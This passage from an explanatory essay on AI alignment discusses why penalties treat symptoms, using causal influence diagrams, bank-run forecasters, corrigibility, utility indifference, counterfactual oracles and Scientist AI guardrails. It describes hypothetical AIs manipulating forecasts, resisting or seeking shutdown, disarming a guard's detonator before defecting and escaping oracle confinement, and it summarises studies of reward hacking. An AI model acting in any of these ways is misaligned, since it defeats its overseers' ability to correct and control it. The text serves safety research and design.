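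The designers could use a language model as the penalty predicate to judge every plan. It would catch many substitutes that a list would miss, but the planner's search would still tend to find bad plans that the model failed to penalise. Alternatively, they could train the AI itself to act on the principles, so that it no longer looked for ways round them. They would then have to show that training had produced this motive and not merely good behaviour in the training situations.

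Recent results suggest that training can shape a model's motives broadly, for better or worse. The post describes one model that was trained only to write insecure code and then behaved badly on unrelated tasks. Another became malicious after exploiting loopholes in training, but not when its trainers had told it that doing so was acceptable. A penalty might therefore teach a general lesson, but not necessarily the one its designers intended. The post describes alignment as tractable but unsolved. People can still trick models into breaking their principles, models sometimes break them unprompted, and most have had to behave well only over short periods.

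Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. In *No, alignment isn't solved*, by the news outlet Transformer, Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that models now understand human values "fairly innately". He also expects that developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes, whereas the programmers in Yudkowsky's story lose the ability to edit their AI before they discover its last flaw. Jan Leike, who leads a team working on alignment at Anthropic, agreed that developers can improve safeguards step by step, but said they were still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet truly superhuman. His concern also applies to the clinic's AI, which gives ordinary care only until it can do something worth 110.

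In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a few humanlike drives, such as a strange version of curiosity, would not produce a good future for people. Flourishing humans are rarely the most efficient means to some other end, so a superintelligent AI would have to care about human flourishing for its own sake. On this view, leaving one important value out of an AI could be as dangerous as leaving one important outcome off a list of penalties.

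### What happens when an objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies such omissions in a mathematical model. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something a person cares about. The person's utility U rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

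Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because these are easier to measure. With an invented starting point, and zero as each attribute's minimum, the result could be:

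| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 8 | 19.7 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does some good at first, because the community had slightly too little revenue and engagement. After that, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy rises with every attribute it mentions and the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute. The harm depends on how low the minimum is. Their main theorem assumes that any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every number u, the set of feasible states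 with a utility of at least u must be compact, which here means that every attribute stays bounded within it. Under this assumption, fully optimising an incomplete proxy eventually takes the person's utility below any given level, however low, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, they prove that if the assumption fails, some incomplete proxy does not guarantee such a loss.

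The theorem applies to every incomplete proxy. A person who cares about 100 things and mentions 99 can lose as much as someone who mentions a single thing, if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Adding a penalty is like adding another attribute to the proxy. It protects that attribute, but the robot can still take resources from whatever the proxy omits.

The comparison is not exact. A targeted penalty depends only on whether an event occurred, whereas the theorem's proxies rise continuously with each attribute. The theorem also describes a robot that optimises without limit, and the recommendation system would have done some good if it had stopped partway. The theorem shows that a nearly complete list of penalties offers no general guarantee, but it doesn't predict that every incomplete list will fail.

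Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. An ideal impact measure would achieve this, but they acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is hard. In the second, the person updates the proxy at regular intervals. If the person always names the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, a robot that wastes no resources can make guaranteed improvements in small steps. This resembles patching, but the person changes the proxy before the damage outweighs the benefit. It works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with the updates, but in Yudkowsky's story the programmers eventually lose the power to make them.

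Marklund and colleagues ask instead how much information designers would have to provide. They agree that designers can typically patch any particular failure once they have identified it, but think there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a safe objective must contain at least

D/p

bits of information about what the designers value. Here p is the highest chance that a capable AI could bring about any one specified outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer among those an arbitrary objective would produce. Designers need more information when p is small because the AI may be unable to reach the first acceptable outcome they specify, so they have to specify many alternatives.

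Suppose that true values run from −1 to 1, that optimising an arbitrary objective gives a value of about 0.01, and that safety requires 0.5. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, roughly the text of a short novel. But the amount could be much larger. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one safe outcome for an AI that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

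They apply this conclusion to objectives learned from human feedback or derived from a constitution, as well as to objectives written in code. But their main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Language models seem to generalise more widely than that, so they may need far less information. The theorem also concerns an AI that fully maximises a fixed objective, which most deployed systems do not explicitly do.

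Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting an AI's capability can make it more useful when its objective is crude. Such an AI can lead to better results than having no AI, as long as it cannot pursue that objective too effectively.

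## Penalising a symptom versus removing an incentive

A penalty treats only a symptom if it leaves the agent's reason to influence the world unchanged. Designers can often check this by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If the diagram isn't enough to tell, they need to do a numerical calculation.

### Finding incentives in a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows an agent's decision, its utility and the other variables that matter, with arrows from causes to effects. For the bank-run forecaster, it has two paths:

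report → run → score

report → score

The first path exists because depositors react to the forecast and the score depends on whether a run happens. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) contains much the same diagram for any system that earns reward by answering questions correctly.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define the incentive more exactly. Take any variable X, and let X_d be the value it would have if the agent made some other decision d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every best decision, there is some d for which

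E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

The right-hand side is the expected utility of the best decision. The left-hand side is the expected utility of that same decision if X took the value it would have had under d and the decision kept all its other effects. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence on X matters to its utility.

The forecaster's best report is that a run is certain, which makes the real risk 85% and gives an expected loss of 0.15. If the depositors instead behaved as they would after a forecast of no risk, while the designers still scored the forecast of certainty, the risk would fall to 25%. The forecast would then be wrong three times out of four, and the expected loss would rise to 0.75. Influencing the depositors therefore lowers the forecaster's expected loss by 0.60, so the forecaster has an instrumental control incentive on the run.

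Designers rarely have such numbers, but they can sometimes rule out an instrumental control incentive from the arrows alone. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to the utility. Without such a path, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on X, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. A path shows only that some set of numbers would produce the incentive, and the real numbers may not.

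*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer has a reason to influence attendance. Illness affects attendance too, but the lecturer's decision does not affect illness. An earlier version of the theory considered only whether controlling a variable would be useful, so it implied that every chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if the program has no way to do so.

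The method has limits. The designers must know what causes what, and the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

### A penalty adds a path

When the designers subtract λ for a run, they add a second utility node, worth −λ if a run happens and 0 if it doesn't, with an arrow leading to it from the run. The agent maximises the sum of the two nodes. All the old arrows remain, so the agent can still use its report to improve the score through the run, and it can now also use the report to avoid the penalty. Any other added term can likewise give the agent new things to influence, but it removes an old incentive only if it happens to offset another term exactly.

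The household robot gains nothing from breaking the vase. Its route affects both the delivery time and the vase, but before the penalty only the delivery time affects its utility. The straight path would have been worth just as much with an unbreakable vase, so the robot had no instrumental control incentive on the vase. A penalty gives it one, in the form of a reason to keep the vase intact, and that reason only has to outweigh the time lost on a detour. A penalty on bank runs has to compete with the forecaster's existing reason to cause one, because a run already helped its score.

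Everitt and colleagues show how designers can remove a path, using the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a point for each click. Posts can change users' opinions, and it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on opinions. If the designers penalised polarising political posts, the system could stir up users with posts about crime instead.

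One proposal is to change what the system is scored on. A separate model of the user's original preferences predicts how many clicks each post will get, and the system earns the predicted clicks. It still gains by choosing posts the user would like, but no longer by changing the user's opinions. This works only if the model describes the user as they were before the system influenced them. One way to build such a model is to train it on posts that users saw individually, so that earlier posts had not changed their opinions.

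### The bank run with a penalty

A diagram doesn't show which way the forecaster will push the risk. For that we need the formula q = 0.25 + 0.6p, which gives the real risk q after a report of p. With a penalty of λ for a run, the expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) + λq = 0.25 + 0.25λ + (0.1 + 0.6λ)p − 0.2p²

| λ | Loss if it reports 0 | Loss if it reports 0.625 | Loss if it reports 1 | Best report | Real risk |
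|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.234 | 0.150 | 1 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.297 | 0.235 | 1 | 85% |
| 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.359 | 0.320 | 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.859 | 1.000 | 0 | 25% |

A report of 0 has an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.25λ, and a report of 1 has 0.15 + 0.85λ. These are equal when λ is one sixth, so the forecaster switches from one extreme to the other at that value. The honest report never has the lowest loss. The p² term is negative, so a graph of the loss curves downwards on both sides and its lowest point is always at one end.

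In the earlier comparison, influence over the depositors was worth 0.60 to the forecaster without a penalty. It is worth 0.54 with λ = 0.1 and 0.90 with λ = 0.5, but in the second case the forecaster uses it to keep depositors calm. A small penalty therefore weakens the incentive slightly, while a large one reverses its direction and makes it stronger.

A penalty can also make an honest forecaster dishonest. Suppose regulators lend money to banks with alarming forecasts, so that a higher forecast p reduces the real risk of a run, q = 0.8 − 0.6p. The honest report is 0.5, which is also the best one. At 0.5, the squared error is 0.25 whether or not a run happens, so the forecaster has no instrumental control incentive on the run. If the designers add a penalty with λ = 1, the best report becomes 0.64 and the real risk falls to 0.42, because the forecaster now exaggerates the danger to bring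 in the regulators.

If depositors ignored the forecasts, the expected penalty would be the same for every report, and the forecaster would still do best by reporting honestly. The penalty therefore distorts the forecast only when the forecaster has influence, which is the case the designers added it for. Penalising the report itself would be worse, because it would encourage false reports even about events the forecaster cannot affect. Oesterheld and colleagues reject adding such a penalty to the scoring rule for this reason.

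Research on shutdown buttons has found a similar reversal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though rational agents have reasons by default to resist being shut down. The makers could offer it a bonus for being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) uses a setting from Elliott Thornley's work, in which an agent can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or stop people from pressing it. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the agent will stop people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects when nobody presses it, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. The agent will therefore resist shutdown if the bonus is too small and seek it if the bonus is too large.

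### Cancelling an incentive exactly

An added term can cancel an incentive if it is exactly the right size. The correction for groups of similar banks, for example, cancels q(1 − q), the part of the forecaster's loss that comes from the run's unpredictability. Only the inaccuracy, (p − q)², remains, so an honest report scores best. The path through the run is still in the diagram, because the score would change if the real risk moved and the report did not. But that change could only make the score worse, since an honest report already has a loss of zero.

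For a single bank, the designers cannot estimate q from a group. They would need a model of how depositors react, and a small error in that model can undo the correction. Suppose they believe that q = 0.25 + 0.5p, when the true slope is 0.6. For a report that a run is certain, they would give back 0.188 instead of 0.128, and that report would again score best. Even if they believed the slope was 0.58, the best report would be 70%, while the real risk after that report would be 67%.

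The forecaster must also know how depositors react. If it is unsure, it is also unsure of q, and some of the old incentive returns because it can lower its expected loss by choosing a report whose effects are easier to foresee.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, gives a general method for making an agent indifferent to a chance event X, which either happens or doesn't. The designers compare worlds that have the same history up to X. Among these, let U₁ be the average utility if X happens and U₀ the average if it doesn't. Where X happens, they replace the utility u by

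v = u − U₁ + U₀

They leave every other utility unchanged. The agent then expects the same utility whether or not X happens.

Armstrong imagined a guard who will blow up an AI if it turns against people. The danger is that the AI takes control of the detonator first. Suppose cooperating is worth 10 to the AI, defecting successfully 100, and being destroyed 0. If it defects at once, there is a 99% chance that the explosives destroy it, so defecting is worth only 1. Disarming them first is risky but raises the value of defecting to 80, so the AI does that. Under v, being destroyed after defecting is also worth 100. The AI therefore defects immediately without touching the detonator, and the explosives almost certainly destroy it.

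The correction removes the AI's reason to interfere with the explosives, but not its reason to defect. It also removes the deterrent. An AI that could not disarm the explosives would originally have cooperated, because 10 is more than 1, but under v it defects.

No fixed bonus would have the same effect. If the designers always gave the AI 100 utility for being destroyed, it would try to get itself blown up when it expected only 10 from cooperating. Armstrong's correction depends on the history, so it adds 100 after a defection but only 10 after cooperation.

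The designers don't have to understand what the AI values, but they must be able to read and change its utility function. In the online discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, one reader objected that an AI's utility calculation may not be a separate piece of code. This is a serious obstacle for trained neural networks, which may not contain a utility function at all.

Another reader suggested that an agent indifferent to dying could buy a lottery ticket and arrange to be killed if it lost, so that only the wins would count. This trick fails against Armstrong's formula, because the ticket has already lost in both of the worlds the formula compares, but it can work against other corrections. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent that makes cars and can gamble on doubling its output. Before gambling, the agent builds a small arm that will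 press its shutdown button if it loses. Two of the correction formulas give the agent a reason to build the arm, because they calculate its compensation by going back one step in time. A correction can also start too late. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a simple version that compensates a system for what it expected after reaching the place where people can press the button, so the system may gain by never going there.

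Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply a correction to a robot that already has a penalty. The robot works at a concert, where it first gives wristbands to people it judges to be 18 or over and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Its reward rises by 1 for each drink it sells and falls by 1 each time it asks for identification. People check 1% of its decisions at the door and penalise it by 1 for each mistake they find. Half of the visitors are adults, and judging age by appearance is right two thirds of the time.

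The robot earns about 0.50 per visitor if it goes by appearance and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it gives everyone a wristband despite the penalty. By these figures, the penalty would have to be about 250 before the robot stopped, and it would then ask for identification from everyone who looked too young.

After the robot has given out the wristbands, Armstrong and O'Rourke instead add a correction that cancels the profit it expects from drinks. The robot then gains nothing by giving out extra wristbands, so it decides who gets one based on appearance, and it still serves the people who have them. However, it has no reason to protect the correction, since deleting it would not change the robot's expected reward.

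### When suppressing the outcome is enough

Designers may not need to remove an incentive if the penalised outcome is the only harm and the agent has few substitutes for it, or only harmless ones. A careful penalty on leaks from the chemical factory can meet these conditions. The agent gains from filling orders quickly, not from leaking, so if people object to rushing only because it can cause leaks, it doesn't matter that the agent still values speed. The penalty must still be large enough to deter leaks even on the most valuable order.

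A penalty can also help choose between options that are otherwise equally good. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 10% and 90% would both prove accurate and have the same expected loss. If some other safeguard limits the forecaster to accurate reports, even a tiny penalty on runs makes it choose 10%, because the penalty doesn't have to outweigh a gain in accuracy.

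Designers can test whether a penalty has dealt with more than a symptom by asking whether the agent would still gain by influencing the same variable if the named outcome were impossible. If it would, the penalty has treated only a symptom. If the vase couldn't break, the robot would have no use for it. But the clinic's AI would still gain by changing its patients' brains in some other way if heroin didn't exist.

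Designers with a simulator could remove the outcome from the simulated world and watch whether the agent still tries to influence the variable. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a shortcut for some events. If an agent receives the same fixed reward whenever an event happens, whatever else it has done, it behaves as though the event were impossible. But this works only if the agent cannot change the event's probability, and designers usually penalise events that the agent can influence.

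Whether a penalty is enough depends on what else the designers score the forecaster on. Suppose it predicts both bank runs and whether depositors will move their savings to a rival bank. Even if a government guarantee made runs impossible, the forecaster would still gain by making depositors' behaviour more predictable, so a penalty on runs would leave that incentive in place. If the designers score it only on predicting runs, it has nothing to gain from influencing depositors once runs are impossible. A large enough penalty is then all the designers need if they only want to prevent runs, but not if they also want depositors to know the risk.

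## Designs that remove the incentive instead of penalising the result

The bank-run forecaster gains by causing a run because depositors react to its report and its score depends on what they do. Designers can remove this incentive without choosing a penalty weight. They could score the forecaster only on reports that nobody reads, or calculate its score as if depositors had not reacted. They could also score it against a rival, so that neither gains from a more predictable world, or train it only on records that its reports cannot affect.

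### Scoring only unread answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape human control, and could give an answer that would lead people to release it.

After the oracle answers a question, a random draw determines whether anyone will see the answer. In the rare cases where nobody will, an automated system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle receives nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

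R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here E is the event that the answer stays hidden, and I_E equals 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't. F is the quantity the question asks about, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle gains nothing from an answer that people read, even one that would persuade them to release the oracle, so it does best by answering as if nobody will read the answer. A hidden answer can't affect F, so the proper scoring rule rewards honesty.

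Suppose the risk of a bank run is 30% when no forecast appears, slightly more than the 25% that follows a forecast of no risk. The counterfactual oracle then reports 30%. It has no incentive to frighten depositors, but publishing its report still raises the risk to 43% (0.25 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.43). Its forecast is accurate only for a world in which depositors never saw it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the companies earned between 0 and 25. If people saw them, each company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of its forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and the only published forecast that would have come true was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

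Sometimes people need a forecast of what would have happened. In the Covid-19 example, the officials' reaction made every published forecast wrong. A counterfactual oracle would forecast many cases, and the officials would order distancing in response. The forecast would be useful even though those cases never occurred.

The design works only if the oracle cannot manipulate the automated scoring system or influence whether its answer stays hidden. The scoring system must also have access to the true answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when nobody has seen the oracle's answer. And people must not ask a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is hidden. If they did, and published the second oracle's forecast of 30%, the real risk would be 43%. The first oracle would predict this and report 43%.

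Training is also slow. If the designers hide one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns only from that one, and nobody else can use it. Training on hidden answers also never tests how the oracle behaves when its answers have effects, which is the weakness Rubi and Johannes saw in training on past data.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. People read every answer, so the oracle still gains by making its answers come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this design least suitable for questions where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely. Questions about bank runs may be among these.

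### Giving no credit for gains through a protected variable

A counterfactual oracle needs real cases in which nobody reads its answer. With a good simulator, designers can instead calculate what the score would have been in such a case, both for systems that answer questions and for systems that act. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) suggests doing this for variables it calls delicate, such as a user's political opinions. These variables are easy to manipulate, and it is hard to specify what their values should be.

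The designers draw a causal diagram and mark the delicate variable. They choose a default action and estimate how the variable would develop if the agent took it. For every action the agent considers, they calculate the utility with the delicate variable set to that estimate and count the action's other effects as usual. The agent takes the action with the highest calculated utility. It has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate variable, because changing that variable no longer affects its utility.

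In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate, they evaluate every plan as if the person had stayed put. The short path then counts as blocked whether or not the agent pushes, so the agent takes the long one.

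Farquhar and colleagues point out that a penalty of 11 for pushing would also work here, since 10 − 11 is less than 1. But if the short path earned 20, the agent would push the person despite the penalty. A path-specific objective would send it the long way however much the ice cream was worth.

The agent can still respond to events it did not plan. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, which is now open. It won't stop to help, since the objective gives it no reason to care about the person.

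A path-specific objective therefore removes a reason to cause harm but doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid it. If the household robot's designers marked the vase as delicate, the robot would still take the straight path and break it, because it never had an incentive to break the vase that the method could remove. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only when the delicate variable is stable, meaning that an agent with no motive to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident, and they think stability is hard to prove.

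The researchers tested the method on simulated systems that recommended ten types of article to ten types of user. Users became more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, the simulation replaced the worst systems with copies of the best, which favoured systems that had made their users more predictable. When the researchers selected systems with a path-specific score instead, users' preferences changed more slowly, accuracy was about the same and training took less than 15% longer. Preferences still drifted because accurate systems kept showing users the topics they already liked, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

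The designers also need a correct causal diagram, a way to observe things like opinions, and a moral judgement about which variables are delicate. When effects develop over several steps, experiments alone cannot provide the necessary estimates, because nobody can observe how a user would have reacted to this week's posts if last week's posts had not changed their opinions. A simulator can estimate that reaction, but only as well as it models people.

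For the bank run, designers could use this method to score each report as if no forecast had appeared. The best report would again be 30%, and publishing it would again raise the risk to 43%.

### Scoring predictors against each other

Designers who want a forecast to stay accurate after publication have to let people react to it. They can still remove the advantage of a predictable outcome by using two forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's.

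Suppose the forecasters report p₁ and p₂, and depositors respond to the average, so the real risk is q = 0.25 + 0.3(p₁ + p₂). Both expected losses contain the unpredictability term q(1 − q), which disappears when we subtract one from the other. The first forecaster's loss, minus the second's, is

(p₁ − q)² − (p₂ − q)² = 0.4(p₁² − p₂²) − 0.5(p₁ − p₂)

This is lowest at p₁ = 0.625, whatever the second forecaster reports. The same is true for the second forecaster, so both report 62.5%. The forecast is accurate, but publishing it raises the risk from 30% to 62.5%.

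Competition does not remove every reason to influence depositors. If the second forecaster reported that a run was certain, the first could accurately forecast 79%. But it would do better by reporting 62.5%, even though the risk would then be 74%, because the lower report keeps the risk further from its rival's forecast. Competition can also fail if depositors react too strongly. Suppose the risk is 1.2 times the average report, minus 0.1. If both forecasters report 50%, they are right, but one of them can win by reporting that a run is certain. This raises the average report to 75% and the risk to 80%, so its squared error is 0.04, against 0.09 for its rival.

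*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) proves a more general result for conditional predictions, which state what would happen after each action someone might take. In the earlier medical example, where treatment A cured half of patients and B a quarter, a single forecaster gained by understating A's cure rate.

In Hudson's design, two or more forecasters report a cure rate for each treatment. The doctor considers only the most favourable report on each treatment and uses the treatment with the highest rate. Each forecaster's score is its accuracy on that treatment minus the average accuracy of the others. If one forecaster understates A's cure rate as 20%, the other can report the true 50%. The doctor then uses A, and the honest forecaster outscores the other by (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09 on average. If one forecaster exaggerates B's cure rate as 60%, the doctor uses B, and an honest rival outscores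 that forecaster by about 0.12.

Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the real probabilities, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning no forecaster can do better by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the doctor uses the better treatment and the reports about it are honest. Unlike a reward for good results, this score does not require anyone to specify how much each outcome is worth. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can give this guarantee, so such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

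In another of Hudson's examples, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A single forecaster that maximises its accuracy score predicts exactly 70% for these patients, because they then receive no extra care and their 90% death rate is fairly close to the forecast. When forecasters compete, each does best by honestly predicting the risk with and without extra care, so the hospital can choose the care that saves more patients.

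The guarantee is weaker for treatments the doctor rejects. Nobody can check those predictions, so a forecaster can be slightly wrong about them without losing anything. A very inaccurate prediction is riskier, because a rival might persuade the doctor to use that treatment and then beat the forecaster. Under further conditions, the doctor can make honesty strictly best for several treatments by choosing among them at random, and can leave out any that would be unacceptable.

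The assumption of shared knowledge matters because a forecaster that knew more about B than its rival would expect to win whenever the doctor used B, so it would have a reason to steer the doctor towards B. Hudson thinks this is less of a concern when one model makes both predictions, but would like a theory that does not need the assumption.

The forecasts must also affect the outcome only through the choice among the listed actions. In Hudson's example, a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, so a forecaster can still influence what the diner orders there. A more detailed list reduces this influence. The forecasters can search a long list quickly by comparing one half with the other and then repeating this with the better half, so a thousand actions take about ten comparisons.

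Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let the models learn during training how their predictions changed a simulated person's decision. Models trained without competition predicted the results of the chosen actions very accurately, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the person's results stopped improving. Models that competed with a copy of themselves became more accurate on both measures, and the person's results kept improving.

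In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than training that ignored the effect on the decision. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule and the way the person combined predictions. Competition can therefore counteract the incentive in a small artificial setting, but we cannot infer from these results how often ordinary training creates it.

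### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose keeping the effects of a system's predictions out of its training. Their Scientist AI design contains a predictor that estimates how likely ordinary-language statements are to be true. LawZero, the organisation behind the design, describes the predictor as having no stake in the outcomes its predictions cause.

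The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that nothing may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor for the effects of deploying its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. Developers therefore could not subtract points in training even when a forecast caused a bank run.

The developers start with a fixed set of records and mark each one as a fact, such as a measurement, or as something that somebody said. If a manager claimed that a bank was safe, they record only that the manager said so. The predictor then has to work out whether the claim was true, instead of learning to talk like the manager. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this stops the predictor from imitating the goals and deceptions in human writing.

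Training then moves the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a broad set of initial assumptions on the records. Events after a prediction is published can't change those records or probabilities, so the predictor can't improve its training score by changing the world.

The predictor can still learn how its predictions would affect events. The developers train it to answer questions such as "how likely is a run if we publish a forecast of 30%?", where the right answer is 43%. A separate program, the scaffold, uses these answers to find a forecast that would still be accurate after publication, in this case 62.5%. If several forecasts would be accurate, the scaffold chooses by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm. Developers may use the results of published forecasts as data for a later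 predictor, but not to adjust the current one.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the requirement. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them must not affect the training. Their example is a marker that moves left or right along a line. The predictor's forecast of a step to the right also sets the chance of that step, within limits. Any forecast within those limits is accurate, so a predictor could steer the marker towards +10 without losing accuracy. But a predictor that treats left and right symmetrically must reverse at −5 whatever push it gives at +5, so it cannot steer towards +10 from both places. It could still steer the marker towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

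### A guardrail that checks for harm

An honest forecast can still be harmful, so the scaffold also contains a guardrail. The designers name a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of H with and without the release. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of H by a chosen amount α or more, the scaffold withholds it. The log-odds of an event with probability q are ln(q/(1 − q)).

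If H is a bank run, withholding the forecast leaves the risk at 30%, which has log-odds of −0.85. Publishing the accurate forecast raises the risk to 62.5%, with log-odds of 0.51. The increase is 1.36, so with α = 1 the scaffold publishes nothing. Withholding the forecast makes a run less likely, but depositors learn nothing about the risk. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and note that situations where silence is dangerous need a separate analysis. Depositors might, for example, take a missing forecast as a bad sign.

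The guardrail is a constraint, and someone still has to define H. Bengio and colleagues do not attempt this, and suggest that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. Their design doesn't need a definition that robust, because training never rewards the predictor for finding gaps in it. This advantage is smaller when the guardrail checks plans from a separate agent that searches for high scores, as the clinic's AI does.

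### What the safety bound depends on

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit set by the designers. They prove that

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped into narrow bands by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictor's settings are still random. Training can multiply that share by at most C. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

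The result is reassuring only if R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small for harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

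Errors in a real predictor would probably not be independent. One false belief, such as "flattery never hurts anyone", could lead it to approve thousands of harmful replies. The argument also does not cover harms that one wrong prediction could easily cause. A false alarm might start a bank run, so the bound is more reassuring about a long campaign to destabilise banks than about one bad forecast.

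They expect C to be small because nothing in training points towards dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by coincidence. The online post *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* includes a similar argument. A predictor that could tell when training had ended might start to pursue a goal, but it might equally crash or display a picture of a paperclip, because its training score would have been the same in each case. There is therefore little reason to expect goal-seeking in particular.

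But predictors with equal training scores may not be equally likely, since training may favour simpler ones, as Hubinger argued. If an ability to plan helped a network predict well, C could be large even though nothing in training rewarded harm. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would have to show up in the predictor's written explanations or make a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

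Nobody can currently calculate R or C. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training losses, but failing to find them would not prove it. The bound also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, which may miss hazards that the records contain no evidence of. It does not cover misuse of an honest predictor, interactions between predictors, or the safety of agents built around a predictor. Because the guardrail checks answers individually, designers must separately establish that the risks from many acceptable answers do not add up to an unacceptable one.

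Much of the design is still a specification. Bengio and colleagues state what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but they do not provide an algorithm for it or test whether a trained predictor has the properties they want. Developers would have to train the predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model. *AI Safety* (2026) supports the approach but treats the predictor as one part of a larger system. The predictor would forecast the effects of a proposed action, such as installing a software patch, and the rest of the system would provide independent verification and operational controls.

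## What happened when trained systems were penalised

Unlike a planning agent, a system trained by reward learns only from the penalties it receives, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what it learns from them. Penalties have most clearly worked against bad actions that a simple program can recognise.

### Actions that a program can check
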